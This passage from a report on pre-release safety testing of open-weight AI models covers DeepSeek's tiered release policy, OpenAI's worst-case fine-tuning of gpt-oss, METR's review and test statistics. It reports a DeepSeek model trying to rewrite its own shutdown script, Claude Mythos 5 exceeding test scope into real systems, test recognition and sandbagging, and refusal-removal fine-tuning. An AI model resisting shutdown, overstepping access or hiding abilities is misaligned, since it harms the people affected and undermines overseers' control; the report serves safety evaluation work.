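One workable compromise is to keep the fixed line but exempt a model if its developer can name a published model that is at least as capable in the same risk area, and show this by testing both in the same way. The minority-language model could then be published, but the exemption would never let people download a model more capable in that risk area than one already available.

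### DeepSeek's release policy

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that combines the two standards. Comparisons with other models determine how much scrutiny a new model gets, and red lines limit which of the more capable models DeepSeek may publish.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, by the journalist 程 (2026), gives the most detailed account of how it works. In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For each risk, they record the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the marginal and cumulative contributions. Recording the cumulative contribution partly addresses drift, because it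 makes the company look at more than the latest step.

DeepSeek then assigns the model to a tier.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release) and approval from the ethics committee |
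| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval from the ethics committee |

The safety margin is the distance between the model's estimated risk and the red line. DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre overall benchmark results can therefore still be placed in L3 for a particular area, such as chemical and biological risks. For L2 models, DeepSeek must also consider a staged release.

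Approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website and API does not carry over to its weights, because people who download the weights do not get the provider's filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that about a week before the policy came out, the outside evaluator Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% with them. 程 lists testing without the filters as a condition for L2, while TechNode reports that this condition applies to every model whose weights DeepSeek may publish.

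The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. They come from DeepSeek's management and from its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of the teams that release them. That separation is useful, but the final decision rests with a committee of DeepSeek's own people, some of whom work on the products.

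If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the most capable models. DeepSeek will summarise test results and its reasons for release in each model card, but outsiders may be unable to check whether a margin was large or very small. 程 lists quantifying the margin among the problems that the whole industry has yet to solve. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts more generally whether companies will keep voluntary commitments that conflict with their commercial interests.

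The tiers also shift as other models improve. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 in some risk area and the leading hosted model scores 70. A DeepSeek model that scores 60 is in L2. If a competitor publishes the weights of a model that scores 65, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1, where it needs neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval. A model that scores 72 is in L3 today but drops to L2 once the leading hosted model reaches 80, and L2 doesn't explicitly require a documented safety margin.

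How much this matters depends on the tier. L1 models cannot give people more capability than they can already download, because a stronger model is already public. L2 models can, and as hosted models improve, L2 expands to include more dangerous models. The red-line analysis is then the main protection, and it works only if DeepSeek doesn't move the line. If DeepSeek published the red line with a date, outsiders could check whether it had moved.

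### Naming the likely misusers

A red line such as "must not help criminals attack a hospital" is too vague to test. Testers have to decide which criminals they are worried about, because a professional gang and a teenage amateur need different kinds of help, and a model could be very useful to one and useless to the other.

In April 2026, Zhang read the safety policies of 12 AI developers to see how they describe people who want to use AI to make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Magic, which builds coding models, was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe such people at all. Large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had disclosed little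 on the subject, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

Zhang proposes describing each misuser by six attributes, and works through two examples.

| Attribute | Radicalised researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Little experience beyond consumer apps | Intermediate |
| Knowledge of the field | Graduate training in microbiology | Knows the basic concepts but little about the target |
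| Organisation | Works alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Equipment | Shared university laboratory | Commercial hacking tools and rented infrastructure |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to one week |

The researcher and the criminal group call for different tests, though both might be described as "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the biology, so a quiz on biological facts reveals little about the danger. Zhang suggests testing whether the model can help with planning and logistics, using participants with doctoral-level training instead of undergraduates. The criminal group lacks knowledge of its target, so testers should check how much the model speeds up research on the target over several connected sessions. Knowing which tests to leave out helps considerably when testing lasts only two weeks.

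A profile also helps testers decide how hard to push the model. Testers can concentrate on jailbreaks if the misuser can only type prompts, but they need to try fine-tuning if the misuser can alter the weights. When the misuser already knows how to do part of a task, testers can give the model hints for that part, so that it doesn't fail at a step the misuser could do without help. They should also match the computing budget to what the misuser could afford. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could generate more text, which suggests that earlier tests with small budgets underestimated the danger.

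Comparisons with existing models also need to specify who the misuser is. A new model might help a novice much more than existing models do but help an expert no more, so two companies that report low marginal risk may have had different people in mind and measured from different baselines.

The profiles are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. Zhang based the money levels partly on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than about $50,000 in today's dollars. The time levels draw on American terrorism cases and on how long hackers go unnoticed inside a network. Most of those people had no AI to help them, and Zhang accepts that AI may shorten the planning. A developer that names one likely misuser may also overlook another, so it makes sense to test for at least one low-skilled person and one highly skilled group.

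Once a model's weights are published, misusers can share modified versions of it. The lone researcher in Zhang's example could not afford to retrain a large model and might not know how, but could download a modified version for free if a better-funded group removed the model's refusals or trained it further in biology and posted the result online. Limits on one misuser's money and AI skills are therefore a poor reason to skip tests of a modified model.

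## Testing the model as downloaders will be able to use it

People who download a model get it without the server's filters and can train it further. Testers therefore need to examine the model without those filters, and then again after changes that a capable user could make. DeepSeek's policy also calls for tests without server-side filters, though according to 程, the company had removed the policy from its website by December 4, a day after publishing it.

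### Which version to test

A developer can test one model in at least four forms, which correspond to different users.

| Version | Who might use it |
|---|---|
| The model behind the developer's filters | Customers of the hosted service |
| The published weights, unchanged | People who run the model on their own machines |
| A version trained to comply with harmful requests | Skilled developers, and people who download their modified copies |
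| A version trained toward a dangerous skill | A well-funded team, and anyone it shares the result with |

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it. That group could then publish its modified version. Testers who only type prompts and score the answers learn the minimum that a modified model could do. Modifying the model themselves gets them closer to the maximum, but the result is still an estimate because another group may have better training data or more time.

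Refusals can hide much of what a model can do, because a model that refuses a test question gets no credit for it, even if it could have answered correctly. The framework uses the term "safety gap" for the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards, and cites evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. If so, a developer that tests only the version with safeguards will underestimate the dangerous abilities of its largest models the most.

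People can also weaken safeguards by accident. According to the framework, fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can erode a model's refusals. A company that trains a downloaded model on its own documents could end up with a less cautious model than the one the developer tested.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data appears to be one of the most durable defences, and filtered models resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers patch after training. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information it finds with a search tool. Testers should give the model web access in at least some tests, or they may overestimate how much filtering helps.

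### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss. Other developers had estimated the possible harm from such releases by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the refusal rate measures only the released version. They instead ran a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which a developer trains its own model further in a dangerous skill to estimate what others could do with the weights.

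The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but the team left that out because gpt-oss was far from a high level of this ability and seemed unlikely to reach it with a little extra training.

The researchers imagined someone who wanted to misuse gpt-oss and had expertise in machine learning, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. Acting as this person, they trained gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models, with OpenAI's best methods. They aimed to stop it refusing requests and to make it as good as possible at biology tasks with a web browser and at hacking challenges with a command line.

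OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and its own hosted model, o3. For biology, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent what someone might get by jailbreaking o3. The table shows how gpt-oss did on four biology tests after the extra training.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
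|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | About the same as all three |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

On the long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. Testing only the released version would not have shown this. On both tests of laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model still did worse than the experts.

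OpenAI also ran four tests with the biosecurity group SecureBio. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking are missing from this comparison because they came out after SecureBio finished its analysis.

The extra training improved hacking ability much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. The team also tested the models on simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps to complete an attack. All the models scored zero there unless they had hints.

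Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks. When the fine-tuned version had a browser, it did not try to use it 74% of the time. It failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches, not because it lacked security knowledge.

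OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing the weights. First, its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after the extra training, the model did not reach the company's "High" level in either area. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Second, OpenAI argued that the release would add little risk, because on most of the biology tests at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any extra training of its own. Wallace and colleagues still thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download.

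The comparison was stricter on gpt-oss than on the other open-weight models, because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The others would probably have scored higher with fine-tuning. This difference supports the claim about marginal risk, but has no bearing on whether gpt-oss was below the High level.

### METR's review of the study

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method. METR (2025) did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR initially received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

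METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The adopted recommendations included fine-tuning on material closer to ProtocolQA and showing how scores changed as the model used more computing power per question. METR considered five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and the other partly addressed.

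The last recommendation was to set clear criteria for deciding when a model is High. This mattered because the biology result depended heavily on ProtocolQA. The stronger model, o3, had already beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. An early version of ProtocolQA had also overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI had to correct it and run every model again.

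OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore check much of the testing but not how OpenAI reached its verdict from the scores. A developer could avoid this problem by giving reviewers its thresholds before the first test, even if it has good reasons not to publish them.

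The review also left out harm by people who build on someone else's retraining, a risk particularly relevant to open weights. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result. Someone else could then build on the start-up's model without paying for that work. OpenAI assumed a misuser with a large budget, but METR was not asked to consider one who benefits from another organization's even larger budget.

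### What later models have changed

Being weaker than o3 is much less reassuring in December 2026 than it was in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models were still well below expert hackers. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by April 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance.

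Open-weight models have also improved at the general skills that gpt-oss lacked. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a command line. The open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%, compared with 73.8% for Google's hosted Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores don't measure hacking ability, but if poor tool use was what limited gpt-oss, a model without that weakness might gain much more from training on hacking.

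A developer can still reuse OpenAI's method, but can't rely on its finding that training on hacking adds little. The developer also needs newer comparison models, and may have to add one during testing if a competitor publishes a stronger model.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. Inkling accepts text, images and audio. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. The company released them on July 30.

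The company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. It also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, for instance because it handles images and sound or is easy to customise. A weaker model may deserve as much attention as a stronger one if many more people can run it. Even a compressed Inkling needs several high-end chips, but Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists a compressed version of the smaller model that runs on one.

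The internal tests had three tracks. The first tested what the models knew about weapons of mass destruction and hacking, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, from direct requests for harmful content to tasks in which the model operates tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones, in 17 languages and across text, images and audio. Thinking Machines found its models comparable to other open-weight models on all three tracks.

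Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling.

| Outside tester | Subject |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about self-harm, and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Weapons of mass destruction and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and recognition of tests |

Thinking Machines reports that testing found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Where the tests concerned safeguards, it reports that these were not meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards.

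The company then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its weapons and hacking tests. It again found that the models gave misusers no new help, and concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines describes fine-tuning that removed refusals but, unlike OpenAI's, did not train the models toward a dangerous skill. For gpt-oss, leaving out that training would have made only a modest difference, because removing refusals and adding a browser produced most of the gain in biology. The same may not hold for a different model a year later. The assessment is good evidence of what someone could do with a compliant copy of Inkling, but weaker evidence of what a team could do by training it on specialist material.

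Thinking Machines published its conclusions about dangerous abilities but no scores from the weapons and hacking tests, the outside tests or the tests of fine-tuned versions. The safety figures in the model cards come from two collections of prompts that measure refusals, StrongREJECT and FORTRESS. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, 78.0% on FORTRESS's adversarial prompts and 95.9% on its benign ones. Inkling-Small scored 98.4%, 71.6% and 96.9%. These figures are useful mainly to a business that plans to run the model unchanged.

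The Inkling card acknowledges that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests that are indirect or framed as role-play. It advises businesses to add their own filters.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. Thin reporting is not unusual, though. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared company reports with a list of what readers need to know about a test. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test. Without scores, nobody outside Thinking Machines can tell whether Inkling was just below the strongest open-weight model in biology or far below it.

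### An illustrative ten-day plan

The plan below is an example, not a standard that any company follows. It assumes that the developer has already chosen the comparison model and the stopping rule, identified the likely misusers, and got the test tasks and computing power ready.

| Working day | What to do | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the exact version of the model. Run it and the comparison model on a few tasks. Start training the modified versions. | Mistakes in the set-up are cheapest to fix now, and the training needs several days. |
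| 2 | Test the unchanged weights without filters, and count refusals separately from failures. | This shows how much the refusals may be hiding. |
| 3–4 | Test the version that complies with harmful requests, in every risk area. | This version needs the least training, and it shows which area is closest to a red line. |
| 5–6 | In that area, read the failed attempts, improve the tools, raise the limits and repeat the test. | Testers now know where extra effort matters most. |
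| 7–8 | Test the version trained toward the dangerous skill, using the improved tools. | The training and the tools are both ready. |
| 9 | Test refusals, and repeat a fixed set of tasks on the final version. | A late change to the model could make the earlier results out of date. |
| 10 | Compare the results with the stopping rule, and list every unfinished test. | The people who decide need to see the gaps as well as the scores. |

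Outside testers would get access on day 1 and work in parallel. They could take on the behaviour tests and repeat some of the developer's capability tests.

The computing need not take long. Suppose there are 60 tasks, and each of four models (the unchanged model, the two modified versions and the comparison model) attempts every task five times. If each of these 1,200 runs lasts an hour and the team can do 50 at once, they take 24 hours. Finding out why runs failed takes much longer, and the team has to repeat some runs after each improvement to the tools. The plan therefore concentrates the extra effort on one risk area.

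If testers have only three days from the start, they should drop the refusal tests first. Skipping these tests carries a risk, because ordinary users will run the model unchanged and some of them may be vulnerable. But a business can add its own filters to protect those users, while nobody can add a filter to a criminal's copy. Testers should next drop the tests of the unchanged weights, then the tests in risk areas where the model is clearly far from a red line.

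The team would spend the three days testing the compliant version and the comparison model in the most worrying area, with good tools. If both models attempt each of 20 tasks five times, the 200 runs would take four hours on the same assumptions. The team could then spend most of its time reading transcripts and improving the tools. It should skip training toward a dangerous skill only if there isn't time to finish the training, and must then record that it never tested what a well-funded group could do. If the stopping rule requires that test, the weights stay private until someone has run it.

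### How a rushed test misleads

Rushed testing usually makes a model look less capable than it is. Reading the test logs often reveals the problem, but it takes time.

Testers may get a low score because of weak elicitation, such as a poor prompt or too little training. Two signs of this are a comparison model that scores well below its known results on the same tasks and a small prompt change that raises the score a lot. Refusals are another sign, which is why METR asked OpenAI to separate them from failures of ability. A low score is more reassuring when several different methods barely improve it. OpenAI tried other kinds of training and repeated sampling on the hacking tasks, and none added more than four percentage points. Even so, Wallace and colleagues warned that their training data was small and had gaps. For instance, it had no examples of real-world "zero-days", which are flaws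 that the software's maker does not yet know about.

Testers usually cap how many tokens (small pieces of text) a model may use on a task. If many runs end at the cap, or the score is still rising as the cap goes up, the cap is too low to show what the model can do. Testers can check for this by running some tasks at two or three different caps and plotting the scores.

The number of attempts raises a similar issue. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the scores they had that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone using their own computers to search public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably could not.

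**Simple agent tools.** OpenAI gave gpt-oss little more than a browser and a command line. Earlier research found that models do better with software that keeps track of their progress and hands parts of the job to other copies of the model. Testers should look for runs in which the model has the right idea but loses track of its progress, runs into a time limit or misreads a tool's output. gpt-oss had trouble with time limits and tools. Wallace and colleagues attributed this mainly to weak general ability, but they also listed the simple tools as a limitation of their study. Rerunning the failed tasks with better tools would help distinguish the two explanations.

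Developers often keep training a model while others test it, so the version tested may differ from the one released. OpenAI ran its gpt-oss study on a near-final version, so the figures are not exactly comparable with those in the model card. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports significantly less scheming in the released version of Claude Opus 4 than in an early one, but late training could also make a model more dangerous. Testers can detect a change of version by checking the file's digital fingerprint, and can measure its effect by repeating a fixed set of tests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting the affected parts whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes materially.

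**Recognising the test.** A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and this can be hard to see from its answers alone. That is one reason Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues for access to a model's internal workings.

### In-house and outside testers

A developer's own staff have the best access because they hold the weights, know how the model was trained and can use the company's training software. OpenAI's test was demanding partly because the staff playing the misuser had built the model's training methods. Few outside groups could have run an equally demanding test in two weeks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends audits with full access to the weights and internal states, but METR's review of gpt-oss relied on documents and transcripts.

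In-house teams are usually faster as well. They can start before the model is finished, as OpenAI did by rehearsing its method on o4-mini. Outsiders can make up some of the difference if they bring tests they have already built, as SecureBio did. Reviewing the method is also quick, and it works best if reviewers see the plan while the developer can still change it.

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, so staff may stop improving a test once the model passes, even if they don't intend to mislead anyone. Outsiders have less reason to stop there, but the developer often controls what they examine and what they can publish. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between how the draft and the published paper discussed the High threshold. METR complied and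 said that its conclusions had not changed. For Inkling, the public has Thinking Machines' summary of what the four outside groups found. As of August 2026, the list of assessments in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* did not include Inkling.

When time is short, it makes sense for the developer and outside testers to divide the work. The developer can train the modified versions and keep them on its own servers, while the outsiders choose and run the tests and publish the scores without needing approval for their conclusions. The developer could instead give the outsiders the weights, which allows them the most freedom. This is risky even when it plans to publish the weights within days, because if it decides against publishing after seeing the test results, copies of the model will already be outside its control.

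## What the results of a short test can support

After a ten-day test, a team has to interpret several hundred transcripts, a set of scores and a list of tests it did not finish. One successful run is enough to support the claim that the model broke into the simulated network. The claim that publishing the model is acceptably safe also depends on who will download it, how they will change it and how well their targets defend themselves, which no test of the model measures.

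### Four claims, from easiest to hardest

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model did this | One genuine example and a record of the conditions |
| We did not find this with this much effort | A full account of the effort, including the versions, tools, attempts and budget |
| It is no better than model M | The same tests and equal effort on both models, with enough runs to rule out a gap that matters |
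| Its risk is below this line | Evidence about what the model can do, and about how test results relate to harm in the world |

A short test can show as firmly as a long one that a model did something. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and the safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. More runs would not change that finding, but they would give a more precise estimate of the rate. Nine of 43 is 21%, but the true rate on that challenge could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

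A claim based on a short test should state the conditions of the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (December 2026) reported that this OpenAI model had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts. The safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9 rightly concludes that users of the public version might not be able to do the same to a real company. But if OpenAI published the weights, the caveat about safeguards would no longer apply.

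A short test is less informative when a model does not do something than when it does. In June, METR (2026) tried to quickly set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its ability. METR also saw it misread subtle instructions and, on a separate research task, choose poor measures of success, but these failures were not enough to set an upper limit.

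A report that testers found nothing should also say where they looked. In July 2026, after using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and staff found a fourth incident there in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. In July, Anthropic could correctly say that it had found three incidents in the 141,000 transcripts it searched, but not that there were only three.

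Comparing models avoids having to find an absolute limit, but it takes more data than people tend to expect. METR concluded from its 2025 tests that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of working on their own as the leading models of late 2024. Its estimates support that conclusion, since the newest DeepSeek model had a time horizon of 31 minutes and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 had one of 29 minutes. Sonnet's range was similarly wide, at 13 to 58 minutes. With ranges that wide, either model could be well ahead of the other, and the short elicitation may have made the DeepSeek models look weaker.

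A test that finds no difference therefore doesn't show that the new model is no better. If the old and new models each succeed in 30 of 100 independent runs, the new one could still be up to about 13 percentage points better or worse. A developer that wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its model is less than 5 points better needs about 450 runs of each model, even if both score exactly 30%. It should choose the 5-point limit before testing, for the same reason that it should choose the comparison model then.

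A claim that a model's risk is below some threshold needs an argument as well as test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company's precautions would probably limit some kinds of harm. One limitation it states is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Several of the claims depend on precautions that Anthropic controls, such as monitoring how its own staff use the models. These precautions would not cover downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

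### The rule of three

Suppose testers run a model 50 times and it never does anything harmful. The true rate of harmful behaviour might be zero, or low enough for 50 runs to miss. A simple rule gives a limit on how high that rate could plausibly be.

If the model misbehaves with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

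(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The last column in the table uses the ten-day plan's assumptions that each run takes an hour and the team can do 50 at once.

| Runs with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Computing time |
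|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 1 hour |
| 300 | 1% | 6 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 25 days |

The bound means that if the failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n clean results would happen less than one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n. The same rule works for successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts suggest that it would succeed at least 75% of the time on that network under those conditions. An exact calculation gives 78%, because 3/n slightly overestimates the upper bound on the failure rate in small samples.

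Whether 1% is reassuring depends on how many times people will run the model. A service that handles a million conversations could have up to 10,000 failures at that rate. A misuser who needs only one success can keep trying, and 500 attempts at 1% each would almost certainly produce one. At 1 in 10,000, 500 attempts would have about a 5% chance of producing one. A ten-day test can't establish that lower rate unless the runs are much shorter than an hour or the team has much more computing power.

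The table is also optimistic because test prompts are rarely independent. Testers often write a basic request and reword it several ways. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so each rewording adds less information than an independent prompt would. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions of each request and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1.

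A test might use 300 prompts, made by wording each of 30 requests ten ways. If results for different wordings of the same request are uncorrelated, the bound is 1%. If their correlation, r, is 0.5, the prompts are equivalent to about 55 independent trials and the bound rises to 5.5%. If every wording of a request always gets the same result, the prompts count as only 30 trials and the bound is 10%. A team with limited time therefore learns more from new kinds of request than from new wordings.

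No correction of this kind helps when the test differs from real use. The rule of three applies only to the population of prompts that the testers sampled. People trying to misuse a model search for prompts that work instead of sampling at random, then share and reuse them, so a failure that affects one prompt in a million can become common. Similarly, Anthropic could not have found the fourth incident by searching the same 141,000 transcripts more carefully, because it was in a set that the first search had left out.

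### What a clean result does to the odds

A developer usually has some idea of whether a model is dangerous before testing it, perhaps from its size, its training data or the record of similar models. The test result should shift that belief by an amount that depends on how often the test flags dangerous models and how often it flags safe ones.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it crosses the red line. The developer can run a thorough or a rushed version of a test. Both versions wrongly flag 10% of safe models, but the thorough version catches 70% of dangerous models and the rushed version catches 40%. These figures are invented, but their implications for 1,000 such models are easy to work out.

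| Out of 1,000 models | Thorough test | Rushed test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and the test raises an alarm | 35 | 20 |
| Dangerous, but the result is clean | 15 | 30 |
| Safe, but the test raises an alarm | 95 | 95 |
| Safe, and the result is clean | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Chance that a model with an alarm is dangerous | 27% | 17% |

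A clean result from the thorough test lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to 1.7% (15 out of 870). A clean result from the rushed test also lowers it, but only to 3.4% (30 out of 885), about twice the risk that remains after the thorough test.

The difference grows over many releases. If developers publish 20 models, each with a clean result from the thorough test, there is about a 29% chance that at least one of them is dangerous. With the rushed test, the chance is about 50%. Both figures assume that the models are independent. They matter more than the risk from any single model if one dangerous release could do most of the damage.

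The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. If the developer initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%, perhaps because the last version came close to the red line, a clean result lowers it to 7.7% after the thorough test and 14.3% after the rushed one. Two teams with different starting estimates can therefore reasonably disagree about what to do after the same clean result.

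The hardest figure to obtain is the share of dangerous models that a test catches. This share falls if elicitation is poor, or if a model recognises the test or does badly on purpose. METR acknowledged that its setup for the DeepSeek and Qwen models was not robust to deliberate underperformance. METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, because the model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. If that lowered the catch rate to 10% in the example above, the same as the false-alarm rate, the test would be useless, because a clean result would leave the chance of danger at exactly 5%.

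Developers can roughly estimate how often a test catches faults by training models to have a known fault and checking whether testers who don't know about it find it. Faults that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones, so the real catch rate could be lower.

A second test helps most when its weaknesses differ from those of the first. If two rushed tests each catch 40% of dangerous models and their misses are independent, two clean results lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2.3%. But if both tests use the same poor agent tools, the second may miss everything the first missed.

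### Benchmark scores as surrogate measures

Even a perfectly accurate benchmark score is only a surrogate measure of the harm a release might cause. Medical researchers have spent decades working out when to trust a surrogate, and their method shows what AI testing lacks.

In medicine, a regulator who wants to use tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival needs to know whether drugs that shrink more tumours also lengthen life more. It isn't enough to show that patients whose tumours shrink live longer, because those patients may have been healthier to begin with, and would then have lived longer even without the drug.

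Researchers answer that with a trial-level analysis. They take many randomised trials and plot each as a point on a graph, with the drug's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on survival on the other. The surrogate effect in a new trial is a useful guide to the survival effect if the points lie close to a rising line, but not if they are scattered, however well tumour shrinkage predicts individual patients' survival.

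Researchers usually report the strength of the relationship as a correlation, r, or as its square, R², which is the share of the variation in survival effects that the surrogate effects account for. In *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, Chen, Haslam and Prasad (2020) counted a correlation of 0.7 or less as poor and one of at least 0.85 as high. These thresholds equal R² values of about 0.49 and 0.72.

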